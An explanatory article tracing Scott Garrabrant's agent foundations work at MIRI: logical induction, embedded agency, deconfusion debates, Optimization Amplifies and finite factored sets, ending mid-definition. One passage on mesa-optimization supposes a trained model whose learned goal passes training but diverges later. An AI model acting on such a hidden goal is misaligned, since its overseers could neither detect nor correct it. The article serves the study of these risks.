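# Scott Garrabrant on agent foundations as deconfusion research

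## 2014 to 2017: MIRI's research agenda and Garrabrant's work on logical uncertainty

Agent foundations research seeks a mathematical understanding of what agents are and how they reason and decide, as groundwork for aligning AI. An agent here is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, and an AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues goals that are good for people. Much of this research comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, where the mathematician Scott Garrabrant worked until June 2024. Garrabrant thinks that people's current concepts of agency are wrong, and that anyone who built powerful AI with them would be in a bad position. He began looking for better concepts by studying a narrower question, which was what probability a reasoner should give to a mathematical statement it has not yet worked out. He later studied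 the nature of time and the foundations of rational choice.

In the podcast interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, Filan says Garrabrant has a doctorate from UCLA in combinatorics, the branch of pure mathematics that studies finite structures and how to count them. Garrabrant writes in *History of the Development of Logical Induction* that he was already working on logical uncertainty in 2013, when he described his proposal to Abram Demski, whom he knew from a local meetup. Demski turned out to be almost the only other person attempting the same thing. The two started a study group in April 2014, and Garrabrant became a MIRI contractor in 2015. That December, MIRI (2015) announced in its newsletter that he was joining its full-time research team.

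MIRI introduced its technical research agenda on 23 December 2014 in *Our new technical research agenda overview*, with six supporting papers. The agenda took the name "Agent Foundations" when its title changed in 2016. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals its makers give it, how to specify good goals formally, and how to make sure the agent cooperates while its programmers correct their mistakes. Most of the problems they thought people could start on immediately, including logical uncertainty, fell under the first question.

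Soares and Fallenstein argue for doing theory first because testing has limits. They describe a genetic algorithm set to make an oscillator. It turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers, which a simulation of the circuit alone would not have shown. A system smarter than its programmers could surprise them far more badly. Soares and Fallenstein therefore wanted to know exactly what problem such a system is meant to solve and exactly why it should be expected to solve it. The first question could be studied before such systems existed, though the second had to wait for them. MIRI gave much the same reason for its work elsewhere, saying that a large part of the risk comes from people building systems they do not fully understand.

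Soares and Fallenstein took computer chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through a tree of possible moves. Nobody can build the full tree, but without the idea of one it is hard to explain why any practical chess program should work. Soares and Fallenstein hoped to provide a similar description of the ideal for intelligence in general. Their argument relies heavily on this analogy, which makes the project look a little easier than it was, because chess came with fixed rules and a definition of checkmate, and they had to find the equivalent of both.

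### Why ordinary probability theory fails

Soares and Fallenstein explain logical uncertainty with the example of a box. A ball goes in at the top, passes through an elaborate machine inside, and comes out of one of two chutes. You might be unsure which chute because you don't know which machine is in the box. You might also know which machine it is and still be unsure, because it is too complicated to follow in your head. Probability theory handles the first case well but cannot represent the second, because it assumes that a reasoner knows every consequence of its beliefs.

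Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, show precisely how standard probability theory fails to handle logical uncertainty. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, and suppose that it is. Then φ is a truth of arithmetic, so every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability require that if A implies B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B), so a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is something else, the same laws require φ to have probability zero. Someone who has not done the calculation would sensibly give φ a probability of about 10%, but the laws rule this out in both cases.

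The usual defence of those rules has the same problem. According to the "Dutch book" argument, people whose odds violate the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose them money. But a bookmaker who knows one logical fact you don't can also sell you such bets. To be safe from every bookmaker, you would have to know every logical fact. Some earlier writers proposed waiving the rule about A and B until somebody proves that A implies B. That is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the original question of what to believe before there is a proof.

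Logical uncertainty mattered to the agenda because an agent that weighs the consequences of a plan, or the effect of running a piece of software, is nearly always reasoning about consequences it has not fully computed. An agent that is part of the world it reasons about must always do this. Soares and Fallenstein concluded that nobody could call such an agent's reasoning trustworthy without first knowing what good reasoning under logical uncertainty is.

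### A market in mathematical statements

Garrabrant spent most of 2014 and 2015 on two partial answers that he could not combine. One was an algorithm that did well on statements that look random, such as claims about the leading digit of an enormous number. The other, due to Demski, settled in the long run on a consistent set of probabilities. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) reports that people there were surprised that simple methods for achieving one goal seemed incompatible with simple methods for achieving the other. In February 2016, while walking to work, Garrabrant noticed that both were special cases of a single requirement: a gambler who starts with finite wealth and can bet at any time should not be able to win without limit. The core of the proof was done the same day.

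The finished theory describes a market in which each sentence φ of a formal language has a share worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. On day n, a computable procedure posts a price Pₙ(φ) for every sentence, and that price is the reasoner's probability for φ. Meanwhile, a slow "deductive process" publishes theorems, much as a community of mathematicians might add machine-checked proofs to a database.

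A trader has a strategy for each day that determines what it buys and sells, based on the prices up to and including that day's. It is efficiently computable if the number of steps needed to compute its strategy for day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n. Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings under every assignment of true or false to all sentences that is consistent, by simple Boolean reasoning, with the theorems published so far. A trader *exploits* the market if the value of its holdings, across all days and all these assignments, is bounded below but not above, so that it makes unlimited gains from a limited risk. A market meets the logical induction criterion, and is called a *logical inductor*, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

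A trader can be useful without knowing any mathematics, or even what the sentences it trades mean. Suppose a theorem establishes that φ or ψ is true, though neither has a proof of its own. A trader that buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents has spent $5 on holdings worth at least $10. If such prices persisted, it could keep making this trade forever.

Letting traders see current prices causes a problem when a sentence refers to its own price, as in "my price today is below 50 cents". The sentence is true if its price is below 50 cents, so a trader should buy, and false at 50 cents or above, so a trader should sell. If a trader switches abruptly from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents, the market has no price at which it can settle. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require that orders change continuously as prices change, so that between a price where a trader buys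 and one where it sells there is always a price where it does nothing. Garrabrant credits this step to his colleague Jessica Taylor.

The construction lists all the efficient traders and gives each of them budgets, so that no budgeted version can lose more than a fixed sum. It combines these versions into one large trader, with weights that shrink fast enough to keep the total risk finite, and brings in more of the list each day. It then searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain only a tiny amount. Every trader has a fixed positive weight in the combination, so if one of them exploited the market, the combined trader would too, and the choice of prices prevents that. A computable logical inductor therefore exists for every deductive process.

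### The digits of pi

If the sentence "the nth digit of pi is a 7" is priced at 50 cents on every day n, a trader can sell one share a day, receiving 50 cents each time and owing $1 when the digit is a 7, which happens about one time in ten. After a thousand sales, it has received $500 and owes roughly $100. At any steady price p, the seller gains an average of p − 0.1 dollars a share, so selling is profitable if the price stays above 10 cents, and buying is profitable if it stays below. Neither kind of trader can be allowed to profit forever, so the price has to approach 10 cents.

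The example needs to be changed, because a digit may take a very long time to check, and a trader that keeps selling in the meantime accumulates open bets. Every unchecked digit is a 7 in one of the assignments not yet ruled out, and the trader's losses in that assignment have no limit. The trader in the actual proof tracks its unsettled bets, never has more than one share's worth outstanding, and waits for them to settle before selling more. This makes it slow, but the criterion has no deadline.

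The example also has to use digits that are harder to compute. Known methods compute the nth digit of pi in polynomial time, so a trader could work it out on day n, and the price would have to follow the true answer. In their formal example, Garrabrant and colleagues therefore use much more distant digits, whose positions are given by the very fast-growing Ackermann function. They also assume that no efficient rule, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out a subsequence in which 7s are more or less common than one in ten. Given that assumption, the price on day n of the sentence "the nth of these digits is a 7" converges to 0.1.

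The same kind of argument works for patterns that always hold. A program might take longer and longer to run as its input n grows, but always output 0, 1 or 2. The statement that it outputs one of these numbers on input n is quick to write but slow to check. A logical inductor outpaces deduction in the sense that, once n is large enough, it assigns this statement a probability near 1 by day n, however long the program would take to run.

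The theorems establish where prices end up but put no useful limit on how long they take to get there, and in general no computable limit exists. Suppose there were a computable deadline by which the price of every provable sentence had come within any chosen distance of $1. Then one could decide whether any given sentence is provable by searching in parallel for a proof and for a missed deadline. The first search would succeed if the sentence were provable, and the second would succeed if it were not, because the price of an unprovable sentence always stays some distance below $1. But no algorithm can decide provability in general, so there is no such deadline.

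### What the result clarified

The criterion's many consequences are the best evidence that it captures something real. Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen properties that earlier writers had wanted from a logically uncertain reasoner. They designed their algorithm to have two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that ten more follow, including good calibration and accurate beliefs about its own beliefs. At least one of the remaining five cannot be combined with the others. This is a strong result for a field in which it had been unclear what a solution would look like.

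"Logical Induction" states that "Logical inductors are not intended for practical use." It compares its algorithm to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, an ideal that no computer can run but that resembles many methods that work. The hope was that engineers might one day justify a practical approximation by relating it to an ideal whose behaviour they understood. In MIRI's announcement, Nate Soares was "cautiously optimistic" that the work would also help with decision theory. One of his examples was an AI system learning what a person wants by watching them play chess. If the system models the player as a perfect reasoner, it may interpret a blunder as a wish to lose. It would avoid this mistake if it modelled the player as someone who has not worked out all the consequences of a move.

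Deciding is where the result stops short. A logical inductor does not choose what to think about, so nobody can point it at one urgent question. It also has no settled way to answer questions about what would follow from something false. In 1993 a mathematician could say sensibly what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. After the proof in 1994, strict logic allows anything at all to follow. An agent faces this whenever it compares its options, because a deterministic program that considers an action it will not in fact take is considering a logical impossibility. Soares and Fallenstein had wanted a theory of logical uncertainty partly for the sake of this problem, and Garrabrant and colleagues left it open. (Garrabrant later had a different complaint, that logical induction takes time for granted.)

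MIRI (2018) later wrote that logical inductors offer "at least a clue" about why people say "probably" when they talk about mathematics, but not a full account of such reasoning. By then MIRI was calling this kind of work deconfusion, and a partial explanation is progress by that standard.

### How MIRI scored its own progress

MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (March 2018) rates the period's progress in each research area from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"). The first row includes naturalized induction, the problem of how an agent should learn about a world that includes the agent itself.

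| Area | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 (predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Vingean reflection (reasoning about smarter agents) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Error tolerance | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Value specification | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Garrabrant made the predictions for 2018, and he and Soares graded the earlier years. Both were grading progress in their own field, and the first row largely covered Garrabrant's own work. One large result counts for more on this scale than many small ones, so the 5 for 2016 and the 2 for 2017 are about what one would expect given logical induction. The 5 for 2015 is harder for an outsider to judge, because Soares had predicted a 3, the breakthrough was still to come, and the grades counted work that MIRI had not written up.

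Open Philanthropy, an outside grant-maker, had reviewed several MIRI papers and found them "technically unimpressive". In an online discussion headed *Is the logical induction result going to be published/presented at a conference?*, a commenter who took MIRI's side attributed that verdict mainly to two of Garrabrant's papers from before the breakthrough. The commenter agreed that the results were easy once someone was looking for them (one proof had taken less than a week) but was impressed by how Garrabrant had got that far. Reviewers who judge work like this by the difficulty of its proofs will disagree with researchers who judge it by its choice of questions, and MIRI's scores came entirely from the researchers.

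## 2018: Garrabrant's case for becoming less confused about agency

In November 2018, Garrabrant and MIRI each explained why they thought this kind of research was worth doing. MIRI published Garrabrant's explanation, *Embedded Curiosities*, on 8 November as the last in a series of posts on agents that are part of the world they act on. MIRI's own explanation followed on 22 November under the name of Nate Soares, then its executive director, although other staff helped write it. The two overlap heavily, but only the later one uses the word "deconfusion".

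MIRI defined deconfusion as making it possible to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Soares used infinity as an example. When he was ten, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides, which seems to give 8 = 0. The best mathematicians of 1700 were no less confused. In the nineteenth century, Georg Cantor counted two collections as the same size if you can pair off their members with none left over. If you add eight objects to the whole numbers, you can pair the new objects with 1 to 8 and each old number n with n + 8. Nothing is left over, so the size has not changed. Adding 8 and adding 9 give the same result, which is why "subtracting infinity" has no single answer.

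Soares was never as good a mathematician as Cantor, but by 20 he had learned the concepts developed after Cantor and could think about infinity coherently. Similarly, MIRI hoped that a few researchers would sort out the concepts for AI, and that the people who build it could then learn them.

Soares admitted that he was still confused about the central concepts, and that he would have to be careful to avoid talking nonsense if pushed to explain "optimization" or "aiming". He also thought that some dangers arise only once an AI system is reasoning about the real world, which a chess program does not do, but he could not say what that means. A hunter-gatherer who believes that spirits fill the forest is somehow thinking about the real world, and Soares could not explain why this counts when a chess program's reasoning about the board does not.

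Garrabrant writes in *Embedded Curiosities* of being "confused" and of "confusions", but he does not use the word "deconfusion" there or in the other writings from 2018 and 2019 that make his case. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, quote four people at MIRI to illustrate the argument for deconfusion, and Garrabrant is not one of them. The word still fits his work, and Soares's post refers readers to the series by Garrabrant and Abram Demski for reasons to think today's concepts are inadequate.

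### Agents inside the world they act on

Demski and Garrabrant (2019) contrast two agents in *Embedded Agency*. Alexei is playing a video game, which he affects only through the controller and sees only on the screen. He can hold every possible version of the game in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, made of the same stuff, and able to alter herself.

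Standard theory describes Alexei, and its most complete model is AIXI, an ideal agent devised by Marcus Hutter that considers every environment a computer could simulate and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, so it cannot be part of any environment it considers. Demski and Garrabrant wanted to understand Emmy as well as they understood Alexei, and divided the problem into four overlapping areas.

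The first area, decision theory, includes the problem of working out what would happen if an agent took an action that it will not take, which logical induction left open. Suppose an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and knows its own source code and that of its world, which pays out whichever bill it takes. The agent searches for proofs about what each choice would earn. It takes the $5 if it finds a proof that this earns more, and otherwise it takes the $10. If it searches for long enough, it always takes the $5, although you would expect it to take the $10.

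The explanation uses a statement P: "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing." Suppose P has a proof. The agent will find it and take the $5. P is then true, because the agent gets $5 and doesn't take the $10, and logic treats any "if" statement as true when its first part is false. The agent can follow this reasoning, so it can prove that if P is provable, then P is true. By a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955, anyone who can prove that about a statement can prove the statement itself. P is therefore provable, and the agent takes the $5.

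Making the agent slightly uncertain about what it will do often doesn't help. An agent that nearly always turns left may reason that it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and conclude that turning right would be disastrous. Forcing it to try each action at random occasionally gives it real evidence, but sometimes only about what happens when it takes the action unpredictably, not when it takes the action as a policy. For example, a security guard might get away with one unpredictable theft, but that wouldn't show him the result of having a policy of stealing, which is that nobody who can read people well would hire him.

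The area called embedded world-models is about how Emmy can learn when she cannot hold even one complete description of her world in her head. Bayesian learning usually assumes that the truth is among the learner's hypotheses from the start, which is called "realizability". Even without realizability, a learner that gives hypothesis h an initial probability of π(h) can never fall behind h in predictive accuracy by more than log(1/π(h)). But its beliefs may swing back and forth forever, and its probabilities may be badly calibrated. Logical induction was an early attempt at one part of this problem.

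Robust delegation covers agents that build, or grow into, something more capable than themselves. One obstacle is Goodhart's law: a measure that tracks what you want tends to stop tracking it once you optimize for it. Demski and Garrabrant discuss a partial remedy called quantilization, which starts with a set of actions whose value the measure overestimates by an average of at most c, then chooses at random from the fraction f that score best. The expected overestimate is then at most c/f, because in the worst case all the error lies in the actions you kept. The guarantee gets weaker as you optimize harder; if you choose from the top 1%, the limit rises to 100c. It is also unclear where a trustworthy set of actions would come from.

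In subsystem alignment, the danger comes from the agent's own parts. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which Garrabrant co-wrote, introduced the term "mesa-optimization" for cases where a trained model is itself an optimizer. Such a model may have a goal that produced good results in training but produces different results later.

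Testing cannot rule this out in general. Suppose you need a program that prints only 1s, and a single 0 would be a catastrophe. Some programs print 1s for a very long time and then print a 0. As programs get longer, the longest such delay grows faster than any computable function. So in the worst case, no practical amount of testing can show that the program is safe.

### The argument of *Embedded Curiosities*

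Garrabrant concludes that our basic concepts of agency are wrong, because they work for Alexei but fail for Emmy, and real agents are in Emmy's position. He argues that research aimed at more capable systems probably won't correct most of these errors, because it can succeed without doing so. Evolution, for example, produced human brains by brute-force search, without any understanding of agency. Developers could therefore build powerful optimizers while still confused about agency, which Garrabrant says "seems like a bad position to be in". He wants researchers to study the confusion directly.

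Garrabrant treats the puzzles as evidence that something is missing from the theory, and whatever is missing could matter in places nobody has thought of. In most cases he doesn't connect a puzzle to a particular way AI could fail, and he says he isn't worried that real systems will be "too Bayesian". The argument is therefore hard to refute with any one example, but also hard to confirm. He acknowledges that there is a long debate over whether AI safety needs particular conceptual insights and that he has not gone into it, so the "bad position" is the least supported step in his argument.

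Garrabrant recommends curiosity because it leads people to go back to whatever doesn't make sense and recheck their assumptions. People who judge every idea by its usefulness are tempted to rely on shaky assumptions, because they want to reach something solid quickly. He still says that curiosity "isn't the ultimate reason" for choosing these problems, which is the risk from AI. Demski and Garrabrant later compared the difference between their work and most other alignment research to the difference between science and engineering.

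### Why approximate understanding might not be enough

Garrabrant's *Optimization Amplifies*, circulating by late June 2018, gives a reason to think the position would be bad. The number 82,000 can be written using only 0s and 1s in each of the bases 2, 3, 4 and 5. In 2018, mathematicians did not know whether any number above 1 could be written this way in bases 2 through 6. A scientist would have said no, because long numbers are extremely unlikely to have the property by chance and a search up to 2,000 digits had found none. Garrabrant would bet on the scientist, and he would want scientists in charge of averting an asteroid or a plague. He thinks AI is different because optimization makes small errors large.

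A number drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has about a 0.003% chance of being above 4. (Garrabrant gives 0.006%, which is the chance of being more than 4 away from zero in either direction.) If you draw a million numbers and keep the largest, it will almost certainly be above 4. An optimizer also searches through many options and keeps an extreme one, so it can routinely produce results that almost never happen by chance.

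Small changes in the target can also have large effects. If you draw ten numbers uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and keep the one furthest from 0.499, it will probably be near one end or the other, with roughly equal chances. If you draw a million, the winner will almost certainly be near 1. A number near 1 can be up to 0.501 away from the target and a number near 0 at most 0.499, so any draw above 0.998 beats everything at the low end, and a million draws will almost certainly include one. If you then move the target to 0.501, the winner will be near 0 instead.

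Garrabrant concludes that anyone working with strong optimizers needs a mathematician's precision just to get approximately the right result. He aims for the kind of "deep formal understanding" that engineers have of steam engines and rockets. He doesn't demand certainty that a system is safe, which he calls an impossible standard, and he thinks the field needs experimenters too.

One reader objected that the opening puzzle supports the opposite conclusion, because no superintelligence can bring a number into existence and some bets about AI might be just as safe. This is a good objection, and it shows that the argument applies only when the small error lies in something the optimizer can search over or influence. People also keep one another in check without a deep theory of minds, and they might be able to do the same with AI systems that improve gradually. But software that has to withstand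 human attackers already needs more than ordinary testing, and a much stronger attacker would make mistakes more damaging.

### Whether agency has a clean theory

*We are confused about agency* (2026), a post by a researcher in the field, disputes Garrabrant's starting point. It describes the phrase in its title as a sign of membership in the research culture that grew up around MIRI, and as an exaggeration, because economics, statistics, game theory and several other fields already have powerful and largely shared concepts for describing agents. The author thinks there is about a 65% chance that "confused" is simply the wrong description. On this view, agency is like life, about which biologists know some general principles and many separate mechanisms but don't expect a single theory to explain everything.

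One defender replied that expected utility maximization, the standard theory, has enough anomalies to suggest that a much better one is waiting, as physics did before Einstein. Another returned to the comparison with life, saying that biologists before Darwin had plenty of information but lacked the most important concept. The author answered that expected utility works well for ideal agents, and that there is no particular reason to expect an elegant theory of limited ones. A third participant argued that a correct theory of limited agents should turn into the theory of unlimited agents as the limits disappear. The author pointed out that this describes what a clean theory would look like without showing that one exists.

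These arguments depend on which science agency will turn out to resemble, and nobody in the exchange had much evidence about that. Garrabrant's argument requires weaker assumptions than some of his defenders claim, because better concepts could be useful even if they never add up to one theory. The failures of the existing concepts are also more serious than the usual gap between an ideal and its approximations. Demski and Garrabrant object that an embedded agent like Emmy has to solve problems that AIXI never faces, not that AIXI takes too much compute to run.

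*We are confused about agency* also made the more practical objection that researchers who want to make AI safe should work on the confusions that matter most for safety, such as what it means for a system to reliably accept correction. It described curiosity as a useful guide from day to day, but one that often becomes an excuse. The defender who had brought up Darwin thought the narrower approach would fail. A mind that can modify itself may discard any feature that is not central to it, so researchers have to understand what is central before they can rely on anything else. If that is right, the general and practical questions are hard to separate, but the argument depends on AI systems rewriting themselves quite thoroughly.

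### How clearer concepts could make AI safer

Rice and Manheim found that people who defended this research often had different benefits in mind. They set out four cases for what they call work on "highly reliable agent designs" and collected objections from AI safety researchers including Wei Dai, Richard Ngo, Rohin Shah, Paul Christiano and Daniel Dewey.

| Case | What the research would have to provide | Objections |
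|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some insight into topics that matter for safety | It might also speed up the development of more capable AI (Dai) |
| Deconfusion | Less confusion about agency, with or without a precise theory | Other safety research also reduces confusion (Ngo); an imprecise theory would not help enough (Shah) |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build at least one safe advanced AI from the ground up | Good reasoning may be too messy for such a theory (Christiano); applying it may cost too much (Dewey) |
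| Prediction | A theory exact enough to predict roughly how any agent will behave | The objections to precise specification apply to this more demanding goal too |

*Embedded Curiosities* argues for the research as deconfusion, which has the advantage that partial progress counts. Shah raises an objection that is serious for this argument. In Rice and Manheim's terms, a theory is precise if people can build further theories on it, as economists tried to build an account of whole economies on an account of individual choices. An imprecise theory helps only with the step directly above it. Shah doubts that an imprecise theory of agency would be useful, because several steps separate it from a working AI system.

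Garrabrant could reply that he never promised a design, only that developers would understand their systems better. But his *Optimization Amplifies* makes this reply harder to defend. If strong optimization requires a mathematician's precision, being somewhat less confused may not be enough, and he needs the kind of exact theory that Shah and Christiano doubt anyone will find.

Dewey's objection would stand even if someone found an exact theory of agency. AIXI is already an exact theory of one kind of agent, and it doesn't seem to have helped anyone with real systems. MIRI never meant logical induction for practical use. It expected the benefit to come later, once the ideas had become simpler and easier to pass on. That defence works only if there is enough time for this to happen. By 2021 Garrabrant had doubts about the work's usefulness, and in 2024 MIRI judged that the work would come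 too late.

MIRI shared Dai's worry. In 2018 it decided to keep most new results private by default, partly because nobody could predict which insights would also make AI more capable.

### Research without experiments

The dispute over method peaked in August 2025, when Alex Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025) described the field as neither mathematics nor science. Altair, who works in the field, wants to understand something real, but his work consists almost entirely of proving theorems and thinking. He could hardly imagine how an experiment would help. Powerful agents did not exist yet, he wrote, and existing models did not show what he was trying to understand. He also believed people already have the information they need about agents but haven't made sense of it.

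Altair's example was the theory of computation, much of which mathematicians worked out before anyone had built a general-purpose computer. He thought Alan Turing had developed it to build better computers, but commenters pointed out that Turing was trying to solve a problem in pure mathematics. So the example shows that theory can come before practice, but not that people can aim theory at a practical goal in advance, as agent foundations needs to do.

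An anonymous critic wrote the longest reply, arguing that most elegant mathematics never applies to anything and that people remember the exceptions. The critic thought computation may be unusual in having such a neat theory. The critic also pointed out that researchers can already test their ideas on humans and current AI models, and that if a theory of agency doesn't help explain either, there is little reason to trust it about the first really powerful AI. Another commenter, Nate Showell, compared the field to string theory, which physicists also struggle to test.

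The commenter aysja defended the approach with a list of ideas that began as pure thought, from Galileo's concept of instantaneous velocity to Turing machines, and added that most experiments lead nowhere too. The critic replied that scientists had gone on to check the successful ideas against the world. Altair did not disagree. He had not meant all contact with reality by "experiments", and although he didn't have a theory yet after more than three years, he intended to apply it once he did.

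Altair's critics have a slightly stronger case here. A proof shows that the agent with the two banknotes goes wrong, so no experiment is needed for that. But finding out whether the concepts that fix the error describe real AI systems eventually requires examining those systems. Cole Wyeth gave one example of how that might work. He had predicted that language models would be fairly good, without extra training, at predicting data drawn from the distribution in Solomonoff's ideal theory of prediction, and they apparently were. Wyeth called the connection "very loose", and it concerns learning more than agency. Ngo, who had once criticized treating rationality like physics, wrote in the same discussion that he now held something very close to the view he had criticized.

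It is also unclear how anyone would recognize progress before there is something to test. When Altair published *My research agenda in agent foundations* (2023), a reader who thought the field was important still worried about how researchers would know if they were making progress. A defender answered that Einstein noticed something strange about light at 16 and needed about ten years to turn it into a theory. Demanding quick results might have stopped him. This is a reasonable defence of patience, but people on the wrong track can make the same argument.

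MIRI had described the same difficulty in 2018. Once someone has cleared up a confusion, the answer usually sounds obvious, so it is hard to present as an impressive result. Soares knew of no venue in AI that would publish a paper just for making its readers a little less confused. As a check on himself, Altair wrote that if he could not eventually convince other people that his understanding of a concept was valid, he might still be wrong, even if he no longer felt confused.

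## 2018 to 2024: why time became the problem to solve

From about 2018, Garrabrant concentrated on one of his confusions about agency, how to say what comes before what when an agent reasons about its own choices. He explained why in *Saving Time*, a May 2021 post for MIRI. In brief, he describes time as causality, since causes come before their effects, and as where agents learn and make commitments. He calls its passage "a ritual in which opportunities are destroyed and knowledge is created", and he suspects that many theories of learning are confused because they rely on a confused idea of time.

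Garrabrant's shortest definition of agency is "time travel". An agent predicts the consequences of its actions and chooses on that basis, so in one sense the consequence causes the action even though it comes later. In his 2021 interview with Filan, he gave the example of driving to the store because of the food he is going to eat.

This concern led him away from his best-known result, logical induction, which describes prices that improve from one day to the next but assumes the sequence of days without explaining it. Garrabrant told Filan that Demski took logical induction more seriously than anyone else, while his own reaction was that it was built on time and "I don't know what time is yet".

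### Loops

In Newcomb's problem, a very good predictor offers you two boxes, an open one containing $1,000 and a closed one. You can take both or only the closed one. The predictor has already put a lot of money in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and almost nothing if it expected you to take both. Many philosophers would take both, because the choice can't change what is already inside. But people who take only the closed box leave with more money, and Garrabrant thinks an agent shouldn't decide as though it had no control over what the box contains.

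If he is right, it makes sense to think of your decision as coming before the predictor fills the boxes, although physically it comes after. Garrabrant takes this as a hint that there is a "logical time" as well as the time of physics. He admitted he didn't know where logical time comes from or how anyone could learn it. He set that problem aside to work on the loops that arise when the two kinds of time get mixed up.

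He told Filan that the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem has no real loop. A single abstract fact, "what you do", determines both how the predictor fills the boxes and what you choose. A loop appears if you can also partly simulate the predictor, because your choice then depends on a prediction of your choice.

*Saving Time* gives a clearer case, in which two programs play the prisoner's dilemma. In this game each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each program can read the other's code and cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will. They both cooperate, rather than waiting for each other forever, because of Löb's theorem, which was also behind the mistake made by the agent with the two banknotes. If "both programs cooperate" has a proof, each program will find it and cooperate, so the statement will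 be true. The programs can prove this, and by Löb's theorem that is enough to prove that both cooperate. Each program's cooperation then seems to cause the other's. Garrabrant considered giving each program its own order of events, but he thought this causal loop was an important part of what was going on.

### Putting the abstract version first

Garrabrant proposes removing the loops by separating an event from an abstract, coarser version of it, which could come earlier than the detailed version. An agent's model of the consequences comes before its choice, and the choice comes before the actual consequences. In Newcomb's problem, an abstract model of your action comes before the predictor fills the boxes. In the prisoner's dilemma, an abstract proof of cooperation comes before either program runs.

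Judea Pearl developed the best existing account of causal order. In a talk that MIRI published as *Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant called it the best thing to happen to our understanding of time since Einstein. Pearl represents each variable as a point in a graph and draws arrows from causes to effects, with no path leading back to its start. With enough data about the variables, his methods can often determine the direction of some of the arrows.

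Pearl's graphs work less well when one variable is a coarse version of another. Suppose a graph includes the energy of every particle in a gas and the gas's temperature. The energies determine the temperature, so the natural arrow runs from the energies to the temperature, which puts the detailed description first. Garrabrant needs the coarse description first. You could reverse the arrow, but you could also add a second copy of the temperature after the energies. Both copies contain the same information, so you can't tell which one comes first.

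*Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) proves that causal graphs can fail in a related way. Let Y be the average of several numbers, and let Z be Y plus some random noise. If you know Y, learning the individual numbers doesn't help you predict Z. If you know the individual numbers, learning Y doesn't help either, because you can already calculate it. Any causal graph that showed both of these facts would also have to show Z as independent of Y and the numbers together, which is false, so no causal graph can get all the relationships right.

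Garrabrant also objected that Pearl's method starts with a list of variables that somebody has already chosen. In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant (2021) points out that a doctor who misidentifies a symptom may reason badly from then on because the list is wrong. He wanted a method that could also work out what the variables should be.

### Cartesian frames

His first attempt at something better was a theory of "Cartesian frames". *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020) criticizes traditional models for treating the boundary between agent and environment as basic and for assuming a particular way of dividing the world into variables. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) defines a frame as a set of options for the agent, a set of states for the environment, and a rule that gives the resulting world for each combination. You can write it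 as a table with a row for each option and a column for each state.

For example, a driver might value the coast road at 1 in rain, 5 under cloud and 7 in sunshine, and the highway at 5 in any weather. If she commits to the highway, she deletes the coast road's row from her table of values. In the theory, the driver after the commitment is a "subagent" of the driver before it. A sales department is a subagent of its company in the same sense, so you can draw the boundary of the agent around either the department or the whole company.

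After finishing his work on frames, Garrabrant still thought they took too much for granted. A table assumes you can change the row without changing the column, and he wanted to know what makes that possible. The assumption fails in Newcomb's problem if the predictor is perfect, because the table includes an outcome that can't happen, in which you take only the closed box and find almost nothing in it. He also thought frames had mostly failed to capture time.

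This is typical of how he works. He told Filan that when an important concept has parts that don't fit together, he goes down one level to see what it is made of, without trying to reach its most basic parts. He keeps using ideas he knows are wrong for as long as they lead to good ones. He had also spent most of the previous year thinking alone, which he found helpful because he had sometimes made the mistake of averaging his views about what to work on with those of the people around him.

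### Finite factored sets

The result was the finite factored set, which consists of a finite set of possibilities and a *factorization* of that set. A factorization is a set of questions, called *factors*, each with at least two answers, such that every combination of answers fits exactly one possibility. Mathematically, each question is a partition, which divides the possibilities into groups that share an answer.

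For the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3, the questions "is it at least 2?" and "is it odd?" form a factorization because each pair of answers gives exactly one number. For example, "no" and "yes" gives 1. The questions "is it at least 2?" and "is it 3?" do not form a factorization, because no number fits the answers "no" and "yes".

The idea is simple enough that Garrabrant expected mathematicians to have studied it already. A set of four things has 4 factorizations, a set of six has 61 and a set of eight has 1,681. He was surprised that the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, which has over 300,000 entries, did not include the sequence of these counts. He added it in April 2021.

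Once you have chosen the factors, you can define three more terms for any questions X and Y about the possibilities:

- The *history* of X, or h(X), is the smallest set of factors whose answers determine the answer to X.
- X and Y are *orthogonal* if h(X) and h(Y) have no factor in common.
- X is *before* Y if every factor in h(X) is also in h(Y), and *strictly before* Y if h(Y) contains other factors as well.

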